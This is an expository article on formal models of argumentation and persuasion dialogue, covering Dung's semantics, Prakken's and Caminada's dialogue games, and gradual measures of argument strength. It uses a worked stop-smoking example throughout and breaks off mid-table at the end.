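# How arguments and counterarguments decide persuasive dialogues: formal models and evidence

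## Argument graphs, attack and defence

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to represent arguments, the conflicts between them, and the dialogues in which people exchange them. In *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017) attribute its appeal to the fact that people and machines often have to reason from incomplete or inconsistent information, which people do partly by setting out the arguments for and against. Many of the field's examples come from law and medicine. A smaller body of work applies the same models to persuasion, where one party uses arguments to bring another to believe or do something. Its main question is when a better argument, or a better reply to an objection, changes the outcome.

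A conversation about smoking gives the simplest useful case. A health advisor wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking, and the student is reluctant. Their exchange contains three arguments:

- (A) You should join the stop-smoking programme.
- (B) Giving up smoking will make me anxious about my studies.
- (C) The programme includes free yoga classes, which help against stress.

The advisor puts forward A, the student objects with B, and the advisor answers with C. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives a longer version of this example. B attacks A because the anxiety is a reason to stay out of the programme. C attacks B because B assumes that nothing will relieve the anxiety. Nothing attacks C. Drawn as a graph, the conversation is a chain, C → B → A, with each arrow running from attacker to target.

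If argument B attacks argument A, B is a counterargument to A. If argument C then attacks B, C is a rebuttal of B and defends A. Specialists also use "rebutting attack" in a narrower sense, for a conflict between two conclusions, but that distinction isn't needed here.

### Dung's framework

The standard theory of such chains comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Dung defined an argumentation framework, or argument graph, as a pair (Args, Att), where Args is a set of arguments and Att is a set of ordered pairs that records which argument attacks which. For the smoking conversation, Args = {A, B, C} and Att = {(B, A), (C, B)}.

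The theory uses no other information, such as the wording of the arguments, the evidence behind them or the identity of the speaker. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin call this an extreme simplification. They credit it with much of the theory's success, because the same definitions cover several systems of logic and parts of game theory. They also warn against treating the theory as a complete account of argumentation.

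A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

In the smoking graph, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} is not admissible, because B attacks A and nothing in the set attacks B. The set {B} is not admissible either, because C attacks B and nothing in the set attacks C. The admissible sets are therefore the empty set, {C} and {A, C}. This means the advice to join the programme (A) can be accepted only together with the point about yoga (C).

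A semantics is a rule that selects which sets of arguments in a graph count as acceptable. Each selected set is called an extension. Preferred semantics selects every admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set. The smoking graph has one such set, {A, C}.

Grounded semantics works upwards from nothing. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set, apply F, and keep applying it to the result until the result stops growing:

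- F(∅) = {C}, because C has no attackers and so needs no defender.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks A's only attacker.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, and the process stops.

The stopping point is the grounded extension, which is again {A, C}. Dung proved that a graph without an endless sequence of attacks, which for a finite graph means a graph without cycles, has exactly one extension, and that it is the same under all the semantics in the 1995 paper. The choice of semantics therefore makes no difference for arguments in a simple chain.

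Baroni and colleagues describe a second way to reach the same verdicts, which is easier to do by hand. Every argument receives one of three labels. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, or if it has none. It is out if at least one attacker is in. It is undecided if neither condition holds. The grounded procedure begins with the unattacked arguments and follows the arrows:

1. Nothing attacks C, so C is in.
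2. C attacks B, and C is in, so B is out.
3. B is the only attacker of A, and B is out, so A is in.

No argument remains, so none is undecided.

### Reinstatement

At first, the advisor has only said A, so nothing attacks it and A is in. The student then objects with B, which makes B in and A out. When the advisor mentions the yoga classes, B goes out and A comes back in. An attacked argument's return after something defeats its attacker is called reinstatement.

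In *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, Caminada took the labelling rules for "in" and "out" as the minimum that any sensible treatment of reinstatement must satisfy. Caminada showed that the labellings that obey these rules correspond one to one with Dung's complete extensions, which are conflict-free sets that contain exactly the arguments they defend. The grounded extension is the smallest of these sets and the preferred extensions are the largest. Caminada reports a consensus among many researchers that reinstatement is essential to reasoning from revisable information, but concedes that the principle is "not totally uncontroversial". Psychologists have run experiments on whether people's confidence in an argument recovers in the same way.

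Suppose the student then replies: (D) the yoga classes clash with my lectures. D attacks C. Now D is in, C is out, B is in, and A is out again. If the advisor can point to an evening class, A is in again. In a single chain like this, A is in when the number of arguments is odd and out when it is even. Dung opens his paper with the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best, and presents his theory as a formal account of it.

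Only the set of counterarguments has changed, not the wording of A or any fact about smoking. In this theory, an argument's acceptability depends on its position in the graph and cannot be determined from the argument alone. The verdict is therefore only as reliable as the list of arguments. An advisor who never hears about the lectures will conclude that A is in, while a student who is thinking of D but does not mention it is formally justified in rejecting A. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, raise this difficulty for medical conversations, where a patient may be unable or unwilling to tell the doctor everything.

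Dung's graph also cannot represent a partial attack. Free yoga might relieve only some of the student's anxiety, but in the graph, any attack from an accepted argument defeats its target outright. Later "gradual" semantics replace the three labels with degrees of strength.

### When two arguments attack each other

The semantics differ in how they treat cycles of attack. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a patient with high blood pressure, where one argument is for prescribing diuretics and another is for prescribing betablockers. Giving one treatment precludes giving the other, so each argument attacks the other.

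The grounded procedure starts from unattacked arguments. There are none here, so F(∅) = ∅, the grounded extension is empty, and both arguments are undecided. Under preferred semantics, the set {diuretics} is acceptable because it is conflict-free and defends itself: the argument for diuretics attacks its attacker. The same is true of {betablockers}. Neither set can grow without a conflict, so there are two preferred extensions. Each corresponds to a labelling in which one argument is in and the other is out.

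| | Argument for diuretics | Argument for betablockers |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded labelling | undecided | undecided |
| First preferred labelling | in | out |
| Second preferred labelling | out | in |

A cautious doctor who follows grounded semantics commits to nothing, while one who follows preferred semantics still has to choose between two defensible positions. The example then adds a third argument, that the patient has emphysema, which rules out betablockers. Nothing attacks this argument, so it is in, the argument for betablockers is out, and the argument for diuretics is in. Both semantics now agree, although the mutual attack is still in the graph. A cycle is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the two semantics to disagree.

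The same thing can happen to the advisor. In the full version of the smoking example, Hadoux and colleagues have the advisor guess which of two worries the student holds. One is that giving up will bring anxiety about studying, less eating and too much weight loss. The other is that it will bring more eating and too much weight gain. Hadoux and colleagues treat these as alternatives, but both can go in one graph. The worries contradict each other, so they attack each other, and each also attacks A. Under grounded semantics, all three arguments are undecided. Under preferred semantics, there are two labellings, each accepting one worry, and A is out in both.

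The case for preferred semantics is that A fails whichever worry is correct. Caminada examines a parallel example, in which a man is either Norwegian or Dutch and people of both nations like ice-skating, and finds that this reasoning assumes one of the two conflicting arguments must hold. That assumption can fail in the smoking case, since the student's weight may stay the same. On that point the grounded verdict seems safer, although the advisor learns very little from it.

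A rebuttal in this graph can also backfire. If the advisor uses C, the yoga classes, against the weight-loss worry only, C is in and the weight-loss worry is out. But that worry was the only attacker of the weight-gain worry, so defeating it reinstates the weight-gain worry, and A is out under both semantics. This result is absurd for a student who never shared the weight-gain worry, so a persuader has good reason to find out what the student believes before choosing a reply.

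### Persuasion dialogues and two kinds of success

So far the graph has stood still while someone evaluated it. In a dialogue the parties build it as they go, and they do so for a purpose. The most widely used classification of purposes is that of the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, from 1995, which Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reproduce. It has six types:

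| Type of dialogue | Starting point | Main goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | conflicting points of view | resolve the conflict by verbal means |
| Negotiation | conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | make a deal |
| Inquiry | general ignorance | increase knowledge and agreement |
| Deliberation | a need for action | reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | one person's ignorance | spread knowledge |
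| Eristic dialogue (quarrelling) | conflict and antagonism | reach a provisional accommodation |

Real conversations mix these types of dialogue. The advisor and the student are discussing a proposal, which Walton and Macagno classify as persuasion that often takes place within a larger deliberation. If the advisor stops to ask about the student's timetable, the conversation briefly becomes information-seeking.

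According to Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Walton coined the term "persuasion dialogue". He uses it for a contest in which each side may defend a thesis and try to win over the other. Work on automated persuasion usually adopts a narrower setup. In *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018), a software system, the persuader, tries to get its user, the persuadee, to accept one particular argument, the persuasion goal. In the smoking example, the advisor is the persuader, the student is the persuadee and A is the persuasion goal. The student has no thesis to establish and can simply remain unconvinced.

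The advisor's success can be defined as a formal win or as belief change. A formal win is victory under the rules of the dialogue or under a semantics, whatever anyone comes to believe. The advisor wins in this sense as soon as C has been put forward and the student has no reply, because A is then in. Belief change is the difference between what the student reports believing before and after the dialogue. Researchers often measure belief in an argument on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither belief nor disbelief. A student who reports 0.3 for argument A both before and after the dialogue shows no belief change, even if A is in under every semantics that Dung defined.

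Polberg and Hunter complain that researchers often treat winning an argument and convincing someone as the same thing. In their example, a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may hold the winning position in the argument, yet the patient may go on smoking. The example also involves a third outcome, behaviour, since a patient can be convinced and still not stop. A retrospective on Dung's paper, which repeats its title and adds *25 years later*, makes a related distinction between accepting and believing. A person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it to be correct.

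This doesn't make the formal theory wrong, because a semantics can serve as a standard for what a reasonable person ought to accept without predicting what a given person will accept. Atkinson and colleagues use one layer of a model to assess which arguments survive and another to tailor arguments to an audience. Hadoux and colleagues go further in their persuasion system. They use Dung's graph to map the possible moves but drop his semantics because, they argue, persuadees are free to hold their own opinions and need not follow norms of rationality.

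Different kinds of evidence on persuasion also measure different things. A dialogue game with fixed rules yields a formal win, whether the players are people or programs. Trials that question people before and after a conversation with a chatbot measure belief change. In experiments where people rate written arguments, the ratings measure how far they believe or agree with each argument, and researchers can compare these ratings with the labels that a semantics assigns. Records of real debates are harder to classify, because an audience vote or a participant's announcement of a changed mind is some evidence of belief change, but audience members can also vote for the side they think argued better without changing their own views.

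## The rules of a persuasion dialogue and how they decide a winner

An argument graph leaves open who may speak next, whether an objection needs an answer and when the conversation is over, and a formal win in a dialogue depends on all of these. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviewed the rule systems that philosophers, legal theorists and computer scientists had written for such dialogues, and set out the parts that they share:

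- A topic language contains the statements under dispute, such as "the student should join the programme", together with their negations.
- A communication language contains the moves that participants can make with those statements.
- Each participant has a commitment store, the public record of what that participant has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Effect rules specify how each move changes the stores.
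- A protocol takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of moves allowed next, which also settles whose turn it is. If the set is empty, the dialogue has terminated.
- Outcome rules name a winner and a loser, if there are any.

A system also needs a logic, for instance to check whether a speaker's reasons support the conclusion. Some systems add a context of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case. Prakken treats the strategy for playing the game well as separate from its rules.

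### Six moves and their effect on commitments

Prakken found the same six moves throughout the literature, under various names. In the table, p is any statement and S is a set of reasons.

| Move | Meaning | Usual replies | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | why p, claim not-p, concede p | adds p |
| why p | asks for reasons for p | p since S, retract p | none |
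| p since S | gives S as reasons for p | why or concede, for any reason in S | adds S |
| concede p | admits p | none | adds p |
| retract p | withdraws p | none | removes p |
| question p | asks for the other side's opinion on p | claim p, claim not-p, retract p | none |

If C(d) is the speaker's store after dialogue d, claiming or conceding p changes it to C(d) ∪ {p}, and retracting p changes it to C(d) − {p}. Some systems, including Prakken's, also add the conclusion of a "since" move to the store. Some also let a participant answer an argument with a counterargument, which is necessary for the smoking example.

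A participant can ask "why" without giving any reasons, but each reason given in reply can be challenged with another "why". A participant who has no counterargument can therefore still keep the other side answering.

### The smoking conversation under these rules

In this example, "join" stands for "the student should join the programme", "helps" for "the programme helps people to stop smoking", "anxious" for "giving up smoking will make the student anxious about studying" and "yoga" for "the programme includes free yoga classes, which help against stress". The advisor is the proponent of "join" and the student is its opponent. This version allows counterclaims, counterarguments and several moves in a turn, as Prakken's running example does.

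| Turn | Moves | Advisor's store | Student's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, advisor | claim join | join | empty |
| 2, student | why join | join | empty |
| 3, advisor | join since helps | join, helps | empty |
| 4, student | concede helps; claim not-join | join, helps | helps, not-join |
| 5, advisor | why not-join | join, helps | helps, not-join |
| 6, student | not-join since anxious | join, helps | helps, not-join, anxious |
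| 7, advisor | concede anxious; reply that this is no reason for not-join, since yoga | join, helps, anxious, yoga | helps, not-join, anxious |
| 8, student | concede yoga; retract not-join; concede join | join, helps, anxious, yoga | helps, anxious, yoga, join |

At turn 7 the advisor accepts that the student will be anxious and attacks only the step from anxiety to staying out. The student gives way at turn 8. Under the outcome rule for what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it, so the advisor has won.

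Suppose that the programme has no yoga classes and the advisor knows of nothing else that would relieve the anxiety. The first six turns are the same, but at turn 7 the advisor concedes "anxious" and retracts "join". The advisor's store is then {helps, anxious}, the student's is {helps, not-join, anxious}, and the student wins. The advisor's original reason for joining is still on the record, and the student has conceded it, but the lack of one rebuttal reverses the result.

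Both endings require a player to give in, but no rule so far forces anyone to do so. At turn 8 the student could have asked "why yoga?" or looked for a new objection. Without the yoga classes, the advisor could have asked "why anxious?" instead of retracting. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, points out that a player will rarely run out of attacks, because in theory it is always possible to find another argument. A player can therefore avoid losing by arguing until the other gets tired, so a practical system needs a limit. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, run Prakken's rules with language models as debaters and record a draw if there is no decisive outcome after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a human is taking part.

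Prakken addresses this with a rule that determines the current winner at every point in the dialogue. The rule labels moves as Dung-style semantics labels arguments. A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if all attacking replies to it are out. Otherwise it is out. Both "why" challenges and counterarguments count as attacks. The proponent is the current winner whenever the opening claim is in.

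After turn 6 of the smoking dialogue, nobody has answered the student's argument from anxiety, so it is labelled "in". That makes the advisor's challenge at turn 5 "out", the student's counterclaim at turn 4 in, and the opening claim out. The yoga reply at turn 7 reverses each of these labels. The student is now losing, whether or not the student admits it, and has to find a new attack to change that. Under this rule, the advisor must answer every objection to the claim, but needs only one surviving answer to each.

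### One reply or several, and which objections need an answer

Suppose the advisor has two answers to the anxiety objection, the yoga classes and a counsellor who sees students during exams. Under a unique-reply protocol, each move can receive only one reply in the whole dialogue. If the advisor chooses yoga and the student shows that the classes clash with lectures, the advisor can no longer reply with the counsellor. A persuader therefore benefits from knowing which rebuttal is best before using any of them. Under a multiple-reply protocol, the advisor can go back and answer the anxiety objection again, so having several rebuttals is an advantage.

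Prakken accepts that strict protocols may suit disputes with little time, but argues that they can be unfair because some objections become available only after later moves have supplied their premises. For example, while defending the yoga classes, the advisor might mention that the whole programme meets on weekday afternoons, when the student works. This gives the student a new objection to joining, but they can't raise it if they have already used their one permitted reply to the opening claim.

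Protocols also differ in whether a participant may leave an objection unanswered. Walton and Krabbe's system for "permissive" persuasion dialogues, as Prakken describes it, requires participants to reply to every move in the other side's last turn except concessions. They must either challenge or concede each reason in an argument. Thomas Gordon designed the Pleadings Game in the 1990s to model how the parties to a civil lawsuit identify the issues for trial. It requires a response to every open move that is still relevant. Jim Mackenzie's much looser 1979 system lets participants exchange unrelated claims and does not define a winner.

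If every objection needs an immediate answer, a student who raises three at once can expose a gap in the advisor's preparation. If answers can wait, some turn out to be unnecessary. For example, an advisor who has already offered the counsellor doesn't have to show that the yoga classes fit the timetable, because the counsellor alone answers the anxiety objection.

Prakken's 2005 protocols fall between these extremes. In the stricter one, an attack is legal only if it changes the current winner, and the turn passes as soon as it does. The student therefore raises objections to the main claim one at a time, and the advisor needs one rebuttal at each point. A weaker version lets the student add a second objection in the same turn, such as the programme's high cost. The advisor becomes the current winner again only after answering both. Prakken recommends the weaker version for settings such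 as parliamentary debate, where speakers cannot reply to each other immediately.

A rebuttal matters least in dialogues where only concessions and retractions decide the outcome and no rule requires an answer. In such a dialogue, the advisor could ignore the anxiety objection without losing, but would win only if the student gave in.

### Dialogue games that match a semantics

Another family of games starts with a finished argument graph, instead of building one as the dialogues above do, and uses a dialogue to test whether a semantics accepts a particular argument. Caminada describes several in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*. The simplest is the Standard Grounded Game. The proponent puts forward an argument, and the players then take turns, each attacking the argument just played. The proponent may not repeat an argument. Whoever moves last wins. In the chain C → B → A, the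 advisor plays A, the student plays B, and the advisor plays C and wins because the student has no move left.

The result of a single game can be misleading. If the student has two objections, anxiety and cost, and the advisor can answer only the first, then A is not in the grounded extension. But the student will still lose if they play the anxiety objection. To prove that an argument is acceptable, the proponent needs a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does.

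The game is sound if the proponent has a winning strategy only for arguments in the grounded extension, and complete if the proponent has one for every argument in it. The Standard Grounded Game has both properties.

Completeness follows from a numbering that Caminada uses. An accepted argument with no attackers gets the number 1, and any other accepted argument gets one more than the highest number among its attackers. A rejected argument gets one more than the lowest number among its accepted attackers. In the smoking chain, C is 1, B is 2 and A is 3. The proponent replies to each of the opponent's arguments with its lowest-numbered accepted attacker. The numbers then fall with every move, so the proponent never needs to repeat an argument. Play ends at an argument numbered 1, which the opponent cannot attack.

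The proof of soundness works backwards from the end of the game. Every line of play in a winning strategy ends with a proponent's argument that has no attackers, and such arguments belong to the grounded extension. For the proponent's previous argument, the strategy answers each attacker with an argument from the grounded extension, so the extension defends that previous argument and therefore contains it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier argument of the proponent, back to the one that opened the game.

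The two blood-pressure treatments attack each other, so neither is free of attackers and the numbering cannot start. If a doctor opens with diuretics, the opponent replies with betablockers. The doctor's only reply is diuretics again, which the rules forbid, so the doctor loses. This agrees with the grounded labelling, which labels diuretics "undecided".

### Can be accepted, or has to be

The game for preferred semantics allows that repetition. In Caminada's account, the proponent claims to hold a reasonable position that includes the argument, and the opponent tries to expose a contradiction in it, as Socrates did with his discussion partners. For each argument the proponent accepts, the opponent can ask why the proponent rejects an argument that attacks it. The opponent may return to any earlier statement but may not ask the same question twice. The proponent loses by failing to answer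 or by having to both accept and reject the same argument.

The doctor who advocates diuretics now wins. When asked why betablockers are out, the doctor can answer "because diuretics are in", and there are no more questions. The advisor who faced two opposite worries about weight loses. To accept A, the advisor must reject the worry about weight loss, and the only argument that attacks this worry is the worry about weight gain. The advisor must therefore accept the worry about weight gain. But that worry also attacks A, so the advisor must reject it too, which contradicts the earlier answer.

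If an argument belongs to some preferred extension, the proponent can always win by answering only with members of that extension, because they never attack one another and together include a reply to every attacker. When the proponent wins a game, the proponent's answers form an admissible set, which is always part of some preferred extension. A single win therefore proves that the argument belongs to a preferred extension, unlike in the Standard Grounded Game, where one win does not prove membership in the grounded extension. Caminada describes preferred semantics as covering what a reasonable person can accept and grounded semantics as covering what every reasonable person has to accept, and a persuader would like to show the second.

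### Making the grounded game a real persuasion dialogue

In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* (2012), Caminada and Podlaszewski objected that the Standard Grounded Game is not really persuasion, since a single game shows only that one attacker of an argument fails. Their game uses commitment stores and four moves: claim, why, because and concede. The proponent claims that an argument is in. When asked why, the proponent must state that all its attackers are out, and must defend each of these statements if the opponent questions it. The opponent is "maximally sceptical" and concedes a point only when already committed to sufficient reasons for it. In the smoking chain, the student has to concede that C, which has no attackers, is in, then that B is out, and then that A is in.

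To prevent circular reasoning, the proponent may not give as a reason anything they have already stated that the opponent has not yet conceded. Caminada and Podlaszewski proved that the proponent wins at least one possible discussion of an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. Caminada later noted that the proponent may need the opponent's cooperation to win, so this result does not guarantee a winning strategy.

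A slightly larger smoking example shows how. The student has two objections: anxiety, and a timetable clash that affects the whole programme, including yoga. The clash therefore attacks both A and the yoga rebuttal. The advisor can answer that there is an evening group, so grounded semantics accepts A.

If the student asks about the timetable first, the advisor mentions the evening group and the student concedes that there is no clash. The advisor can then answer the question about anxiety by mentioning the yoga classes. If the student asks about the anxiety first, the advisor mentions yoga, and the student asks why the yoga argument should stand. The advisor's only possible reason is that there is no clash, but the rules forbid using it because the advisor has already stated it in defence of A and the student has not yet conceded it. The advisor therefore loses because of the order of the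 questions, despite having a rebuttal for everything.

Caminada's 2015 game removes this problem. The opponent raises one objection at a time, and the proponent can pursue each line until the opponent must retract it. In the example, the advisor answers anxiety with yoga and the clash with the evening group, and wins in either order. One win proves that the argument is in the grounded extension, and the proponent has a winning strategy for every such argument. The game is also much shorter. Caminada describes a family of graphs in which every four extra arguments double the number of branches in a winning strategy for the Standard Grounded Game, while the length of the newer game grows only in proportion to the number of arguments it labels in or out.

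These proofs assume that the graph is fixed. Prakken proved a more conditional result for dialogues in which the players build the graph as they talk. If the dialogue is finite and contains no surrenders, and the players have put forward every relevant counterargument that follows from the statements made so far, then the proponent is the current winner exactly when the defended statements justify the main claim under grounded semantics. The defended statements exclude premises that a player has retracted or left unsupported after a challenge. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* also gives soundness results for dialogues in which participants construct the arguments as they talk. Prakken's condition about relevant counterarguments is strong, because a real speaker may miss an available rebuttal, and then the outcome of the dialogue may not match the grounded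 semantics.

### Norms for a dispute, not forecasts of belief

A concession, like a formal win, need not reflect belief. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who publicly maintains innocence while knowing that the charge is true. The student at turn 8 might likewise concede only to end the conversation. The rules can establish that the student ought to concede, given what both sides have said, but they don't predict whether the student will be convinced. Even Caminada and Podlaszewski's maximally sceptical opponent is an idealisation, because it always concedes when the rules require it.

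Caminada hopes that such games will help software explain its conclusions, for example by answering the objections of a doctor who doubts a recommended treatment. Caminada hypothesizes that these discussions would make people more willing to accept the system's conclusion. The proof that the system can always win does not test this hypothesis. Caminada proposes to test it by measuring users' confidence in the conclusion before and after the discussion.

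As with a semantics, the defence is that the rules set a standard and were never meant to predict how people argue. Prakken adopts the philosopher Lauri Carlson's view that logic defines when a statement is true, while a dialogue system defines when an utterance is appropriate to the purpose of the conversation. The stated aim is to resolve disagreements fairly and effectively, and Gordon intended the Pleadings Game as a normative model of legal procedure. On this view, a person who ignores a good rebuttal breaks a norm but does not refute the theory.

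This defence is convincing for a court, where a judge can impose the result on a party who still disagrees. It is weaker for the stop-smoking advisor, who has no judge and needs the student's agreement. The rules can still identify an objection the advisor failed to answer, or a challenge the student keeps repeating to avoid the issue. Experiments are needed to show whether answering the objection would have changed the student's mind.

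## Formal measures of argument strength

Besides leaving no room for partial attacks, the labels in, out and undecided cannot show that one accepted argument is safer than another. Researchers have proposed finer measures, but these do not all measure the same thing. Prakken (2024), in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, takes three kinds of strength from Aristotle:

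- Logical strength is how well an argument supports its conclusion, either on its own or in the context of a given set of arguments.
- Dialectical strength is how well it can withstand challenges as a discussion continues.
- Rhetorical strength is how well it persuades an audience. Prakken regards this as a psychological matter, which formal principles alone cannot settle.

Evaluations often don't distinguish between these kinds of strength. Prakken cites a test of Debater, an AI system that argues against people, in which twenty annotators judged whether a speaker was giving "a decent performance". It is unclear which kind of strength they were judging.

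The smoking chain can serve as a test case for each measure. In it, the argument about yoga (C) attacks the argument about anxiety (B), which attacks the advice to join (A).

### Degrees instead of verdicts

A gradual semantics gives each argument a number. One of the simplest is the h-categoriser, which Besnard and Hunter introduced in 2001. An argument without attackers has strength 1. The strength of any other argument X is

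Cat(X) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of X's attackers).

In the smoking chain:

- Nothing attacks C, so Cat(C) = 1.
- C is B's only attacker, so Cat(B) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.
- B is A's only attacker, so Cat(A) = 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Before the advisor mentioned yoga, B had strength 1 and A had strength 1/2. The objection had halved A's strength, and the rebuttal restored a third of that loss. If the student replies that the classes clash with lectures, A falls to 3/5, and if the advisor then offers an evening class, it rises to 5/8. As the chain grows, A's strength approaches 0.618, so each further reply changes it less. In Dung's theory, each further reply completely reverses the verdict on A, however long the chain is.

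The formula also works for cycles. The arguments for diuretics and betablockers, which attack each other, both get 0.618. Adding the unattacked argument about emphysema raises the value for diuretics to 0.73 and lowers the value for betablockers to 0.37. According to *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025), every graph has exactly one set of h-categoriser values, but the resulting ranking can differ from the results of the classical semantics.

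An objection with one unattacked rebuttal still has strength 1/2, so an argument A with n such objections has strength 1 / (1 + n/2). Two answered objections therefore reduce A's strength to 1/2, as much as one unanswered objection does, and three reduce it to 2/5. Grounded semantics, by contrast, accepts A if every objection has been answered and rejects it if a single objection is left unanswered.

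Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, compared six methods of ranking arguments, including the h-categoriser, against a list of proposed principles. Four of these matter most here:

- Void Precedence: an unattacked argument ranks strictly above any attacked one, even if the attacked one has a full defence.
- Cardinality Precedence: an argument with fewer direct attackers ranks higher.
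- Quality Precedence: an argument ranks lower if one of its attackers is stronger than every attacker of the other argument.
- Attack versus Full Defence: in a graph without cycles, an argument whose every line of attack ends in a successful defence ranks above an argument whose only attacker is itself unattacked.

All six methods satisfy Void Precedence. The h-categoriser, for example, scores C at 1 and A at 2/3, whereas grounded semantics accepts both without distinguishing them. Bonzon and colleagues consider the principle necessary for any good ranking. It applies less often in systems that build arguments from logical formulas, because these contain virtually no unattacked arguments (*Ranking-based Argumentation Semantics Applied to Logical Argumentation*, 2023).

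The methods differ in which of the other principles they satisfy. Cardinality Precedence and Quality Precedence are incompatible, because Cardinality Precedence ranks an argument with one strong attacker above an argument with two weak ones, and Quality Precedence ranks them the other way round. If each weak attacker has an unattacked rebuttal, the h-categoriser gives both arguments a strength of 1/2. Only two of the six methods satisfy Attack versus Full Defence, and the h-categoriser is not one of them.

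Void Precedence also implies that raising and defeating an objection does not always improve an argument. An unattacked argument already has the top rank, so an objection lowers its rank even if the objection is defeated. This is defensible as a claim about logical standing, but it is only a guess about persuasion, since a listener may trust an argument more after hearing it survive a challenge.

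### Starting weights and support

The h-categoriser gives every unattacked argument full strength, even if the argument is implausible. Quantitative bipolar frameworks avoid this by giving each argument a base score between 0 and 1. They also record which arguments support which. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) explains that a semantics for such a framework needs two functions. One combines an argument's attackers and supporters into a single quantity, and the other uses that quantity to adjust the argument's strength from its base score.

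*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model as two of the most popular choices. DF-QuAD subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results to give a number a. It does the same for the supporters to give a number s. Without attackers a is 1, and without supporters s is 1. Then:

- If a is less than s, the attackers prevail, and the strength is base × (1 − (s − a)).
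- If a is greater than s, the supporters prevail, and the strength is base + (1 − base) × (a − s).
- If they are equal, the strength is the base score.

Let the base scores be 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for C. With no supporters, the calculation reduces to multiplying the base score by a:

- C = 0.7.
- B = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18.
- A = 0.8 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.656.

Without the yoga reply, A would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, so the reply restores most, but not all, of the strength A lost. If every base score were 1, the results would be C = 1, B = 0 and A = 1, which match Dung's verdicts, with A fully reinstated. Whether recovery is partial in DF-QuAD therefore depends on the base scores.

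Now suppose the advisor adds the supporting argument that a friend of the student gave up smoking on the programme, with a base score of 0.5. Then a is 0.82 and s is 0.5, and A rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.864, above its base score.

The quadratic energy model adds the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get a total, z. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the formula for the argument's final strength, which lies a fraction z² / (1 + z²) of the way from its base score to 1 if z is positive, or to 0 if z is negative. With the same graph and base scores as before, A's strength is 0.59 before the yoga reply and 0.69 after it. The reply therefore raises A's strength by 0.10 under quadratic energy, compared with 0.34 under DF-QuAD.

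The two methods also handle multiple attackers differently. If one attacker has strength 1, DF-QuAD's product is 0, and further attackers change nothing. Under quadratic energy, each additional attacker still lowers the argument's strength.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which uses DF-QuAD's predecessor QuAD, describes the result as an argument's overall "persuasiveness" or acceptability. But the formula contains no information about an audience unless the base scores supply it. They can, as in a proposal by Leite and Martins, reviewed by Bonzon and colleagues, in which users of a debate website vote on the arguments. Even then, how much a rebuttal counts depends on the choice of formula, which the votes do not determine.

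### Strength as resistance to future attack

Prakken's measure of dialectical strength depends on how many ways an opponent could still overturn an argument. The calculation starts from a universal framework, which contains every argument that could come up, and the current graph, which is part of that framework. The players may add arguments to the current graph, subject to restrictions. For example, a judge might exclude some evidence.

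The opponent moves first and must lower the argument's current status. The proponent must then restore it, and so on, up to a maximum number of moves. A defeat point is a smallest set of places in the current graph where the opponent can attack and be sure of winning this game. Prakken compares two arguments in two steps:

1. The argument with the better current status is stronger. Under grounded semantics, in is better than undecided, and undecided is better than out.
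2. If their status is equal, the argument with fewer defeat points is stronger.

In the smoking chain, A is in. If the student could still attack A by mentioning the cost and C by mentioning the lectures, A would have two defeat points, A itself and C. B is not a defeat point, because attacking it would only help the advisor.

The advisor can use the count to choose a rebuttal. If the advisor answers the anxiety objection with the exam counsellor instead, and nobody could object to that, A has one defeat point. A is in with either rebuttal, but the counsellor leaves the advisor less exposed. Using both rebuttals also leaves one defeat point, because the student would have to defeat both and cannot defeat the counsellor. The measure is coarse, though, because if the student could attack both, the pair would count as a single defeat point, the same as yoga alone, even though defeating the pair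 takes two successful attacks instead of one.

Prakken uses a similar comparison to test Void Precedence. Instead of defending A, the advisor could drop it and give a new argument for joining, A′, which nobody has attacked yet. If the game ends after one move by the opponent, the result depends on what the student could still say:

| Attacks still available | Defeat points of A, defended by C | Defeat points of A′, unattacked | Stronger argument |
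|---|---|---|---|
| Against A, A′ and C | 2 | 1 | A′ |
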